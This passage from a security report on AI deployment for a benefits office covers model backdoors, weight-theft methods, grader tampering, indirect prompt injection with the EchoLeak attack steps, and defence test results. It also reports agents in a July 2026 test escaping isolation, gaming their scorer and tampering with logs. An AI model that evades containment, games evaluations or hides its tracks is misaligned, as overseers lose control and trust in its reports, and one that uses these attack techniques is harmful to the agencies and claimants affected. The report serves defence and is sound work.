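| Signature | The file has not changed since someone with the key signed it | Whether the model was sound at that point, or a thief had the key |
| Reproducible build | The same inputs and instructions produce the same file | Whether the inputs were clean |
| SBOM | Which components and versions the supplier declares | Hidden additions and flaws that nobody has reported |
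| AIBOM | Which data and limitations the developer declares | Whether the list is complete and the data honest |

Reproducible builds work well for ordinary software, since several people can compile the same code and compare hashes. Reproducing a large model is much harder because few agencies could pay to repeat the training, developers often withhold the data, and small differences in how GPUs order their arithmetic can change the final weights. An agency can more realistically ask for a reproducible build of the inference server than of the model.

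Consider a model whose training an intruder compromised before the vendor signed it. In March, the intruder steals a labelling contractor's password and adds several hundred poisoned examples to the vendor's fine-tuning data. The vendor trains the model in April. It scores normally on the usual tests, none of which contains the trigger. In May, the vendor computes the hash, signs it and publishes an accurate AIBOM that names the contractor's dataset. The benefits office downloads everything in June, and

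hash(file received in June) = hash(file signed in May)

The signature is valid, the AIBOM matches the vendor's records and every other check succeeds, so the office installs a backdoored model. As with poisoned training data, a matching hash cannot reveal a change made before publication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that signatures have the same limit.

If the intruder had instead replaced the file on the hosting site after May, the hashes would no longer have matched and the office could have rejected the file. Such a replacement is a realistic danger. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz exploited weak separation between Hugging Face's customers to gain unauthorised access to private models. An attacker with the same access could have begun altering them.

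In the first case, the vendor's records would still help it trace the affected models and warn its customers once it discovered the March break-in. After the Ultralytics attack, investigators similarly used the provenance records of the first malicious packages to work out where the attackers had got in. Those records were valid because the project's real release process had published the packages.

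### Chips and firmware

Few agencies see the chips their models run on. One company may design an accelerator, another manufacture it and others assemble the server before the cloud provider installs it. Tampering during design or manufacture takes resources that few adversaries other than states have, so a benefits office can reasonably focus more on model files and libraries. The operators of a military system might need to ask where the provider buys its hardware and how it checks deliveries.

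Firmware is a more accessible target than the chip itself because manufacturers keep updating it after the chip leaves the factory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware. It also recommends verified boot, in which each piece of startup software checks the next before running it, and a separate network for managing the machines. In a public cloud, the provider is responsible for most of this work.

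Some accelerators give the customer direct evidence through remote attestation. The chip measures its firmware and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer, and the customer compares the measurement with the manufacturer's published value. A match indicates that a genuine chip is running firmware the manufacturer released. Like a signature on a model, attestation cannot rule out a design flaw or an intruder in the manufacturer's build process.

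### The joint guidance led by Australia

The fullest official guidance on these risks comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which published it on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-issued it. The guidance covers data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. For most risks, it includes a question that an agency can ask a supplier, such as how the supplier verifies that a saved model is not compromised.

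The Centre advises organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, require software and AI bills of materials (SBOMs and AIBOMs), and keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. Contracts should set out who is responsible for what, and can give the agency audit rights or forbid the supplier from training on the agency's data. The Centre leaves each organisation to set its own priorities.

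The Centre's advice on hostile code is concrete and easy to carry out, but its measures against backdoors are less dependable. It recommends initial and periodic performance tests, which can detect a damaged model but rarely a backdoor. It also suggests that fine-tuning a model or pruning it (removing some of its weights) can reduce some poisoning attacks. But backdoors can survive later training, and Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the unwanted behaviour instead of removing it. The benefits office should therefore not assume that its own fine-tuning has removed any backdoor from an imported model.

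The Centre is more cautious about security tools, warning that the effectiveness of model scanners can be hard to verify and telling users to assess them before relying on them. TrojAI's results support that advice, since a detector's score in one test was a poor predictor of how it would do on other kinds of backdoor.

### How an authorized system can contain an unexamined model

Suppose the office uploads its open-weight model to a cloud service with the right certification. The provider's assessors have examined how the service encrypts storage, controls access and installs patches, but not the model, which arrived later as customer content. The provider can still accurately report that its service meets every requirement.

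The office's own authorization should close the gap but can easily fail to. An assessor may list the virtual machine, the operating system and the inference server, then run a vulnerability scanner that compares their versions with a database of known flaws. The scanner may treat a weights file like any other large data file. The security team may assume that the data scientists checked the model, while the data scientists may have relied on the developer's reputation.

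NIST's standard baselines do not guarantee that anyone will examine a model's provenance. Its control catalogue includes SR-4, on the provenance of components, and CM-14, on accepting only signed ones, but neither is in the low, moderate or high baseline. An agency that wants them has to add them when it tailors its controls. The baselines do include general supply-chain controls, but an assessor could apply these to the server and its libraries without asking how the model was trained.

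For a model in the provider's catalogue, the certification may cover the service that hosts the model but not how the developer trained it. A vendor can also replace a hosted model after the agency has approved it, so the agency has to place some trust in the vendor's staff.

The office can close much of the gap by registering every model and adapter as a system component with a named owner. Each entry should record the source, hash, original model and any scan results. The inference server should load only files whose hashes are in the registry, and each new version should need fresh approval. The authorizing official can then see which models nobody has been able to examine fully and decide whether to accept the risk.

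## Stealing model weights and tampering with evaluations

A registry of approved hashes stops the benefits office's server from loading an unapproved model, but anyone who can read the approved model's weights can still copy them. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, a large model released in 2023, and estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief therefore gets nearly all the value of the training for very little money, and can use the model without usage limits or monitoring.

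The office's original model is public, so only its adapter is worth stealing, mainly for what it may reveal about claimants. A defence agency that has trained its own large model would lose much more if the weights were stolen.

### Where the weights are readable

| Stage | State of the weights | Who could copy them |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Readable in server and GPU memory | Anyone who controls the job or the server |
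| Checkpoint folder | Encrypted on disk, but the storage service decrypts them for any account with permission to read | Data scientists; anyone with their credentials |
| Model registry | As above, usually with fewer readers | Registry administrators; release software |
| Transfer to the serving cluster | Encrypted on the network | Whoever controls either end |
| Inference server | Decrypted in main memory as the model loads | Server administrators; an intruder on the server |
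| GPU memory | Ordinarily readable while the model runs | Anyone who controls the server or the GPU's software |

Encryption in storage protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against someone who has a data scientist's password, because the storage service decrypts the file for anyone logged in to that account. The last two stages are harder to protect because a GPU normally calculates on unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware.

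Most people who use a model never need to read its weights, so RAND recommends software interfaces that let staff run or fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. However, popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work require full access to the weights.

### RAND's nine categories of attack

RAND's 38 attack vectors for stealing weights fall into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
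|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking unpatched software |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff; guessing passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings; a forgotten, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; copying a model through queries |
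| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; side channels |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment or code libraries |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a spy among job candidates |

Only five of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists are specific to AI, so protecting weights is mostly ordinary security work. But each category of attack is a separate route to the weights, and RAND warns that extra spending on one does not make up for a gap in another. An agency using a public cloud has to rely on the provider for almost all protection against physical attacks.

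### How long a theft takes

Having reached the weights, a remote thief still has to get them out over the network. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. The transfer time is

time = size / rate

At 100 MB per second, 2 TB takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. At 1 MB per second it takes about 23 days.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the file. Many models still perform decently at four bits per parameter, a quarter of the size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a thief can compress much further, because stolen weights need not be usable straight away and the thief can spend time and computing power afterwards repairing the damage. It estimates that files could shrink 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss.

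| Copy | Size | At 100 MB/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| Four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |
| Compressed 16-fold | 125 GB | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| Compressed 100-fold | 20 GB | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours |

A shorter transfer also gives defenders less time to notice. If they have a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, and it takes *T* days, then

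P(undetected) = (1 − p)ᵀ

If the chance of detection is 10% per day, a 23-day transfer goes undetected about 9% of the time and a 35-hour transfer about 86% of the time.

The main compression tests used models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the trillion-parameter model in this example. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress more easily, but some of that evidence comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker than testing the recovered model. They also assume that the attacker is already on the server and can read unencrypted weights. A defender should plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as a plausible worst case.

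Brown and colleagues studied several defences and favour a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that helps investigators trace a stolen copy. It is cheap and fairly robust, but it only helps after the theft.

### What an outbound limit achieves

An outbound limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre this way, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its network, so the defender doesn't need to know how the attacker got in. The limit doesn't prevent someone from carrying out a disk.

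RAND suggests a hardware-enforced limit of, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year for systems that must withstand ordinary state operations. At that rate, copying the whole model would take twenty years. If *f* is the fraction allowed out each year and *c* is how many times smaller the thief can make the file, then

years needed = 1 / (c × f)

The 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues tested cuts twenty years to 15 months, and their upper estimate of 100-fold cuts it to about ten weeks. RAND foresaw part of this problem and advised setting limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. That margin lengthens the two times to 12.5 years and two years, so it protects well against the tested compression but less well against the upper estimate.

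A per-user limit on data transfers is weaker if a thief can split the transfer across accounts. In one of RAND's examples, up to fifty approved researchers may each take out 1 GB a month. One dishonest researcher would need more than ten years to remove 125 GB, but a thief who controlled all fifty accounts could do it in two and a half months. The same problem arises if the model runs in several data centres, each with its own allowance. The limit therefore has to apply to the total across all accounts and all copies of the model.

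Legitimate output also counts towards the limit. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the defender's two main advantages are that the weights are large and that a model's normal output is largely predictable. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an enormous number of requests every day, so a strict limit could interrupt normal service. Text takes up little space, however. If the benefits office produced 2,000 summaries a day at 3 KB each, it would send out about 2.2 GB a year, or 0.1% of the size of a 2 TB model.

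An outbound limit can protect a very large model that produces text, but it does little for the adapter, the asset the office has most reason to protect. If the adapter takes up 200 MB, a limit just large enough for the daily summaries would let a thief who could use the whole allowance steal it in about 33 days. The office would do better to restrict who can read the adapter and to delete stray copies.

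Experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different system.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is meant to withstand the matching level of attacker on RAND's OC1 to OC5 scale, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

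| Level | Likely to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key-management system, outside security testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, two-person approval, machines not shared with other organisations |
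| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or special tamper-resistant hardware |

SL3 requires that the machines storing the weights serve no other organisation, which rules out an ordinary shared cloud service. RAND suggests a dedicated government cloud network for SL3. It suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4's isolation requirement, although a more specialised service might. In 2024, it judged SL5 impossible with existing technology.

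SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Several layers are needed because a state may have a stock of undisclosed software flaws, any of which could defeat a single layer.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed proposals, and nobody has shown that a system built to SL4 would stop an OC4 attack.

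### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force, sets out more detailed requirements for the top level. The task force is a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and came out in May.

It covers only measures with long lead times. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A company can change its passwords in six months, but it cannot build a shielded data centre or persuade a chip maker to redesign an accelerator. The draft therefore sets long-lead requirements in five areas:

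- **Networks.** The weights stay in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections, and a hardware cap limits how much data can leave each enclave.

- **Buildings.** Facilities follow parts of the US intelligence community's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive material, including shielding against electronic eavesdropping.
- **Chips.** Accelerators decrypt weights only inside themselves, encrypt traffic to other chips and refuse unsigned code, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Current commercial chips fall short.
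- **Staff.** Companies vet and monitor people at five levels of sensitivity, and two people must authorise critical operations on weights.
- **Suppliers.** Companies keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously and inspect components for tampering.

Transfers that exceed the cap must use encrypted physical media, which may make training one model across several sites impractical. The draft does not yet give a figure for the cap. It also acknowledges that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output.

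Thiergart and colleagues wrote the requirements as an overlay on NIST Special Publication 800-53. They keep the existing controls and add guidance or fill in blanks. For example, SC-7(10) already requires an organisation to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test its defences, and the overlay adds the hardware cap. An agency that uses the NIST catalogue can therefore see fairly easily what SL5 would add to a given control.

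The draft says that the complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's level for classified information up to SECRET, but leaves the detailed mapping to later versions. An IL6 authorization is therefore not evidence that a system meets SL5. RAND's original description of SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, which is above IL6.

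The design's main use case is an AI company whose models do research internally. A public-facing benefits service could not run on an isolated network, but a classified military system might use much of the design.

### Comparing a security level with a government authorization

| | Government authorization | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | An official's decision that a particular system may run | A judgement about which attackers a set of defences could stop |
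| Main concern | Confidentiality, integrity and availability for a mission | In RAND's version, theft of weights |
| Who decides | An authorizing official, using an assessment | No recognised outside body |
| Residual risk | The official accepts it formally | The level does not settle whether it is acceptable |

RAND connects the two systems at several points. SL3 includes the safeguards in NIST Special Publication 800-171, which covers sensitive information held by contractors. SL4 includes safeguards comparable to FedRAMP High, now called Class D. But each of these is only one item in a long list of requirements. A Class D service could meet all its federal requirements and still lack the outbound limit that SL4 requires, which is sized to protect weights.

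Authorizations cannot be converted into RAND's levels, because neither measures how often a system would withstand a state attack. RAND describes its levels as a rough guide for calibration, not a compliance scheme. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief or site manager would accredit its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance.

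An agency can still use a security level to make its threat model more precise. An authorizing official who is worried about an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service can use the SL4 list to see which protections for the weights are missing. The list won't show whether anyone altered the tests that the model passed, because RAND deliberately left integrity out of its study.

### How altered or stolen evaluations lead to bad decisions

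Suppose the benefits office will deploy its model for spotting incomplete medical evidence only if it classifies at least 90% of test letters correctly.

A leaked test set makes the model look better than it is. The contractor training the model might find the test letters on a shared drive and include them in the training data, perhaps by accident. If *a* is the model's real accuracy and it has memorised the answers to a fraction *m* of the test, then

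expected score = (1 − m) × a + m

A model with a real accuracy of 85% that has memorised 40% of the test should score about 91%. An authorizing official who approved it on that score would expect about nine errors in every hundred letters, but the office would get about fifteen.

Altering the grader, the software (sometimes another model) that marks the answers, can have the same effect without any change to the model or test. Suppose the model gets 440 of 500 letters right, which is 88%. Someone then changes the grader to discard 25 of the wrong answers as unreadable scans. The score becomes 440 out of 475, or 92.6%, and the office deploys a model it should have rejected. A hash check on the model and the test letters would not detect this. A saboteur could also make a sound model fail, so that the office keeps using a worse one.

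The theft of a red-team report can cause harm without changing any evaluation score. Suppose testers found a wording that makes the assistant overlook missing evidence. The official still approved the system because few claimants were likely to discover the wording, but required the developers to fix the flaw within three months. Once someone steals the report, the official can no longer rely on the wording staying obscure, and should decide again whether to keep the system running, even if the thief has not yet used the report. Until the developers fix the flaw, only the people working on it need the exact wording. The official needs only a description of how severe the flaw is.

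### What the Hugging Face incident implies for scoring systems

The system under test can also attack its own evaluation. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The models were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

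Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found instead that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answer key. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

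About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that the agents spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheated results and also tried to tamper with logs.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI decided which events they would cover. They had to infer the motive from the agents' recorded behaviour and reasoning. Even with these limits, their finding that the agents were not mainly seeking the answers matters for how an agency protects its tests. Protecting the answer key may not be enough, because an agent that is trying to influence the scorer may not need the key. The grader's code, the machine it runs on and the logs that support the score therefore need as much protection as the answers.

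Test environments also need proper monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, before the breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. An agency should be wary of switching off safeguards for a test unless the test environment has equally strong protections around it.

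The benefits office's assistant can only write summaries, so it could hardly attack its own grader. The incident is more relevant to agencies testing agents that can run code. Any agency that relies on a vendor's test results should also ask whether the tested model could have reached the grader.

### Separation of duties, sealed tests and signed results

Separation of duties prevents the people who build or buy a model from also changing its tests, running the grader and approving the result. At the office, the contractor would train the model, a testing team would hold the answers, and a second person would have to approve changes to the grader. RAND recommends two-person approval for code that protects weights, and this works well for evaluations too. RAND's SL4 also delays changes, for example by 24 hours, so that an intruder with two stolen accounts cannot put one into effect overnight.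 These controls can fail if two people collude or one administrator can act through both accounts. A small office with too few qualified people could ask another agency to run the tests.

A sealed test set stays where the developers cannot read it. They submit the model, and the testers run it and return only the score. NIST tested backdoor detectors this way in the TrojAI programme. Sealing works well against simple leaks, but repeated attempts can still inflate the best score. Suppose a contractor submits twenty versions of a model, all with a real accuracy of 88%, to a test of 400 letters. If the versions' errors were independent, chance alone would raise the best score to about 91% on average. The office should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep a second test set for the final decision.

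To test a hosted model, the office has to send its test letters to the operator, which may keep them in a log. The office can keep the correct answers to itself, but it should assume that the operator has seen the letters and replace some of them before the next evaluation.

Signed results tie a score to the exact model, test set, grader and settings that produced it. If someone later edits the report or swaps the model, the signature or the hashes no longer match. But if someone alters the grader before the test, the false score still gets a valid signature. The office cannot hash a hosted model's weights because it never receives them, so it may have only the vendor's version name to identify the model.

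The signature means more if the records behind it are hard to falsify. The grader should run on a separate machine and write to a log that neither the model nor the developers can edit. A second team should grade a sample of the saved answers by hand, including those the grader discarded. In the example of the altered grader, this check would reveal, before the official signed the approval, that 25 readable letters had been marked as unreadable.

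## Attacks through the inference service and its logs

Once the authorizing official approves the benefits office's assistant, it starts handling real requests. People without access to its weights or tests can then attack it through the questions it receives, the documents it reads, the traffic it produces and the records it keeps.

### One request, from login to log

Suppose the office opens a version of the assistant to claimants and gives it two tools, one to look up a claim's status and one to message staff. A claimant logs in and asks whether her medical evidence has arrived. The application searches her file for relevant passages and adds them to her question. The model requests the status tool, the application runs it with her permissions, and the model then writes an answer. A filter checks the answer as the application streams it to her browser a few words at a time. The log keeps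 a copy of the whole exchange.

| Step | Outside user | Author of a retrieved document | Network observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Supplies the login, possibly a stolen one | Takes no part | Sees who connects to the service, and when |
| Retrieval | Affects which passages the search finds | Wrote some of the passages | Sees nothing if this happens inside the cloud |
| Model execution | Chooses the question and reads the answer; may notice delays, which can leak information if tenants share a cache | Can influence the answer but does not normally see it | Sees the size and timing of each piece of the encrypted answer |
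| Tools | Can steer calls within her own permissions | Can steer calls within the user's permissions; sees any that reach a server he controls | Sees connections that leave the cloud |
| Filtering | Sees refusals and can try again | Can word the text to get past the filter | May notice that a refusal is short |
| Logging | Her questions go into the log | His text goes into the log | Sees nothing if the log traffic is encrypted |

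The document's author never logs in, but his text reaches the model after the application has checked the user's identity and her right to open the file. The network observer might be an internet provider or whoever runs a hotel's wireless network. Encryption hides the content from this observer and reveals any tampering, so he can normally only observe the encrypted traffic.

### How indirect prompt injection works

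In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. The user is instead the victim in an indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in a document, email or tool result and the model treats it as the user's own. The attack needs only plain text, according to Microsoft (2025), and the attacker can hide that text from human readers, for instance by using white letters on a white page.

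The damage depends on what the user is allowed to do, because the application usually works with the user's permissions. A claimant can read only his own file, but a caseworker may be able to open 400. If her AI assistant searches all of them, an instruction in one claimant's letter could make it fetch passages from other claimants' files. Limiting each search to the file she has open would prevent this even if the model followed the instruction.

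Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, a set of tools for testing AI agents, distinguish prompt injection from other misleading text by whether the text goes beyond its owner's authority. A job candidate may describe his qualifications, even falsely, but has no authority to tell the recruiter's assistant to hire him. By the same rule, a claimant who exaggerates an illness is committing ordinary fraud, which the office already knows how to investigate, but one who writes in a letter that the assistant should record the evidence as complete is attempting prompt injection, because that decision belongs to the caseworker.

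Companies already use the technique for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of data theft by this route is a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mailbox, files and chat history. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot send out private data. They called the attack EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account:

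1. The attacker sent a long email whose instructions seemed to be meant for the employee. It never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
2. The email covered many common office topics in separate sections. Whichever of these topics the employee later asked Copilot about, its search was likely to find a section of the email.
3. The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in front of it and put it into a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
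4. The address belonged to an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it without a click.
5. The browser blocked images from unknown sites. The researchers therefore sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passed it on to their server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. The employee had to ask Copilot something, but did not have to open the email or click on anything.

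Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The public learned of it on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had used the flaw to take customers' data. Outsiders cannot check that statement because only Microsoft could search its service's records.

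The two companies also differ on how much customers could have done. Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's July 2025 article, which does not name EchoLeak, points out that administrators can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from using them. Both claims can be true, because such labels would not have stopped the email but could have kept the attack from exposing the most sensitive files.

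Reddy and Gujral match each step to controls in the NIST catalogue. Letting an outsider's email into the same prompt as internal files comes under AC-6, on least privilege. The outgoing link and image come under AC-4 and SC-7, which cover information flows and system boundaries. Blocking all outgoing requests would have stopped the theft even though the detector failed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, argues more generally that the danger arises when a system combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

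The benefits office's assistant must handle private data, and some of its letters will come from dishonest people, but it does not need a way to send that data out. If the caseworker's screen shows summaries as plain text, with no images or active links, a letter cannot cause the browser to send data to its author.

### What the defences achieved in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences in simulated settings where an AI agent uses tools on someone's behalf. An attacking model rewrote each hostile instruction up to 12 times, based on the agent's responses. The table gives results for seven of the defences in two of the settings, a personal assistant and a customer-service agent. "Attacks" is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and "usefulness" is the agent's score on its normal tasks when not under attack.

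| Defence | Method | Personal assistant: attacks / usefulness | Customer service: attacks / usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 |
| DataSentinel | Looks for injected text | 41.7 / 77.1 | 43.5 / 92.5 |
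| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and remove injected text | 35.4 / 78.0 | 43.5 / 90.5 |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the actions | 35.4 / 65.1 | 25.9 / 88.5 |
| DRIFT | Limits actions to those the user's request seems to need | 22.9 / 70.5 | 18.8 / 83.7 |
| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from and restricts what it can affect | 0.0 / 33.7 | Not compatible |

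Spotlighting, which Microsoft developed, halved the number of successful attacks on the personal assistant and barely reduced its usefulness. It is worth using alongside other defences but is inadequate on its own. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, an attacker who sent five letters would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, partly because of difficulties in delivering the attack text to it, but the agent lost more than half of its usefulness. The personal-assistant figures come from about 50 attacks, so a difference of four percentage points between two defences is about two attacks and could easily be due to chance.

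Most of these figures come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some others resisted better, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but attacks on the undefended assistant still succeeded more than 20% of the time. The tests also focused on harmful actions, such as changing a payment, so they provide little evidence about an assistant that only writes summaries. The likely harm there is a slanted summary, and nothing in the list of actions would look wrong.

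Many defences had looked much better in earlier tests because those tests used the same attack text every time. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a detector called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. After six rounds of rewriting, 28.0% of attacks got through, although the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. An agency should therefore ask vendors whether they tested against attackers who could adapt.

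The user's wording also affected how often attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues compared requests that spell out the whole action with requests that leave the action to a document, such as "do all the tasks on my list". With the PIGuard detector in place, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request spelled out the action and 54.2% of cases where it left the action to a document. A hostile entry on a to-do list looks like any other entry, so a detector has nothing unusual to find. Caseworkers should ask the assistant to list what a letter requests, then decide themselves what to do.

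Limits on the agent's actions held up better than detectors. Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent may call, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request, and Ma and colleagues found that it reduced usefulness by at most seven points. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 2.6% of hand-written adaptive attacks succeeded against Progent, but it also found a much larger loss of usefulness. In a simulated office workspace, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls, even though no attack there had succeeded without the defence. That study used a weaker model, which may explain part of the difference. An agency has to measure the loss of usefulness and the extra model calls on its own tasks.

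A public chatbot also faces direct attacks, in which a user works towards a forbidden answer over several messages. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) simulated four layers of filtering for government chatbots. The filters detected 72.9% of attacks and flagged 13.8% of harmless messages. Marking doubtful messages instead of blocking them reduced the effective false-alarm rate to 2.9%. The filters did better on attacks that Patil wrote himself than on public test sets (70.0% against 47.0% for one set), so a vendor's results on its own examples deserve some suspicion.

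These results support Microsoft's advice to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the system to contain them. For the office, this means limiting each search to one claimant's file, allowing no outgoing links and requiring a person's approval before anything changes. Detectors can then reduce the number of incidents without being the only protection.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

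An outside user may also try membership inference, which is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the model's training data. If the office fine-tuned a model only on disability claims, confirming that a named person's letter was in the training data would reveal that the person had made a claim.

The attacker needs a copy of the letter, or a good guess at it, and a score *s* for how well the model predicts its words. A model often predicts text it has seen before with more confidence, as Smith and Ingram note. The attacker then compares two likelihoods:

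Λ = P(s | letter in the training data) / P(s | letter not in the training data)

To estimate them, the attacker can train similar models with and without the letter and see how often each kind produces such a score. Suppose 20% of the models trained with the letter produce such a score, but only 1% of the others do. Then Λ is 20, so the odds that the letter was in the training data are multiplied by 20. An attacker who initially put the probability at 1% would raise it to about 17%, which is a strong hint but far from proof.

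Membership inference attacks have mostly performed poorly on large language models. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most attacks barely beat guessing. The training sets were huge, and the models had trained on most texts only about once. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that in several studies reporting success, the "member" and "non-member" texts differed in obvious ways, such as their dates. A program that never used the model could therefore separate them better than the attacks did.

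Membership inference can work, despite the sceptics' doubts. Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models, with up to a billion parameters, and used them to detect whether particular data had been used in training. But the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Few attackers would have the resources to repeat this for a large commercial model.

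All of these findings concern pretraining. They should not reassure an agency that fine-tunes on a few thousand letters over several passes, because each letter then has much more influence on the weights than a document has in pretraining. The agency is better protected by its application, which shows a summary but no word probabilities, although an attacker who has stolen the adapter can compute those probabilities himself.

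### Extracting text and copying the model

Training-data extraction lets an attacker recover text the model was trained on without already having a copy. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text, using an odd prompt that made the model stop behaving like a chat assistant. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported recovering nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards.

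A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data, such as a famous novel that appears many times on the web. A single medical letter is less exposed than a passage that recurs across hundreds of files, such as a clinic's standard report with a doctor's private telephone number. Removing duplicates before fine-tuning therefore protects privacy as well as improving the model. The office can also plant a few invented records in the training data and check whether testers can extract them.

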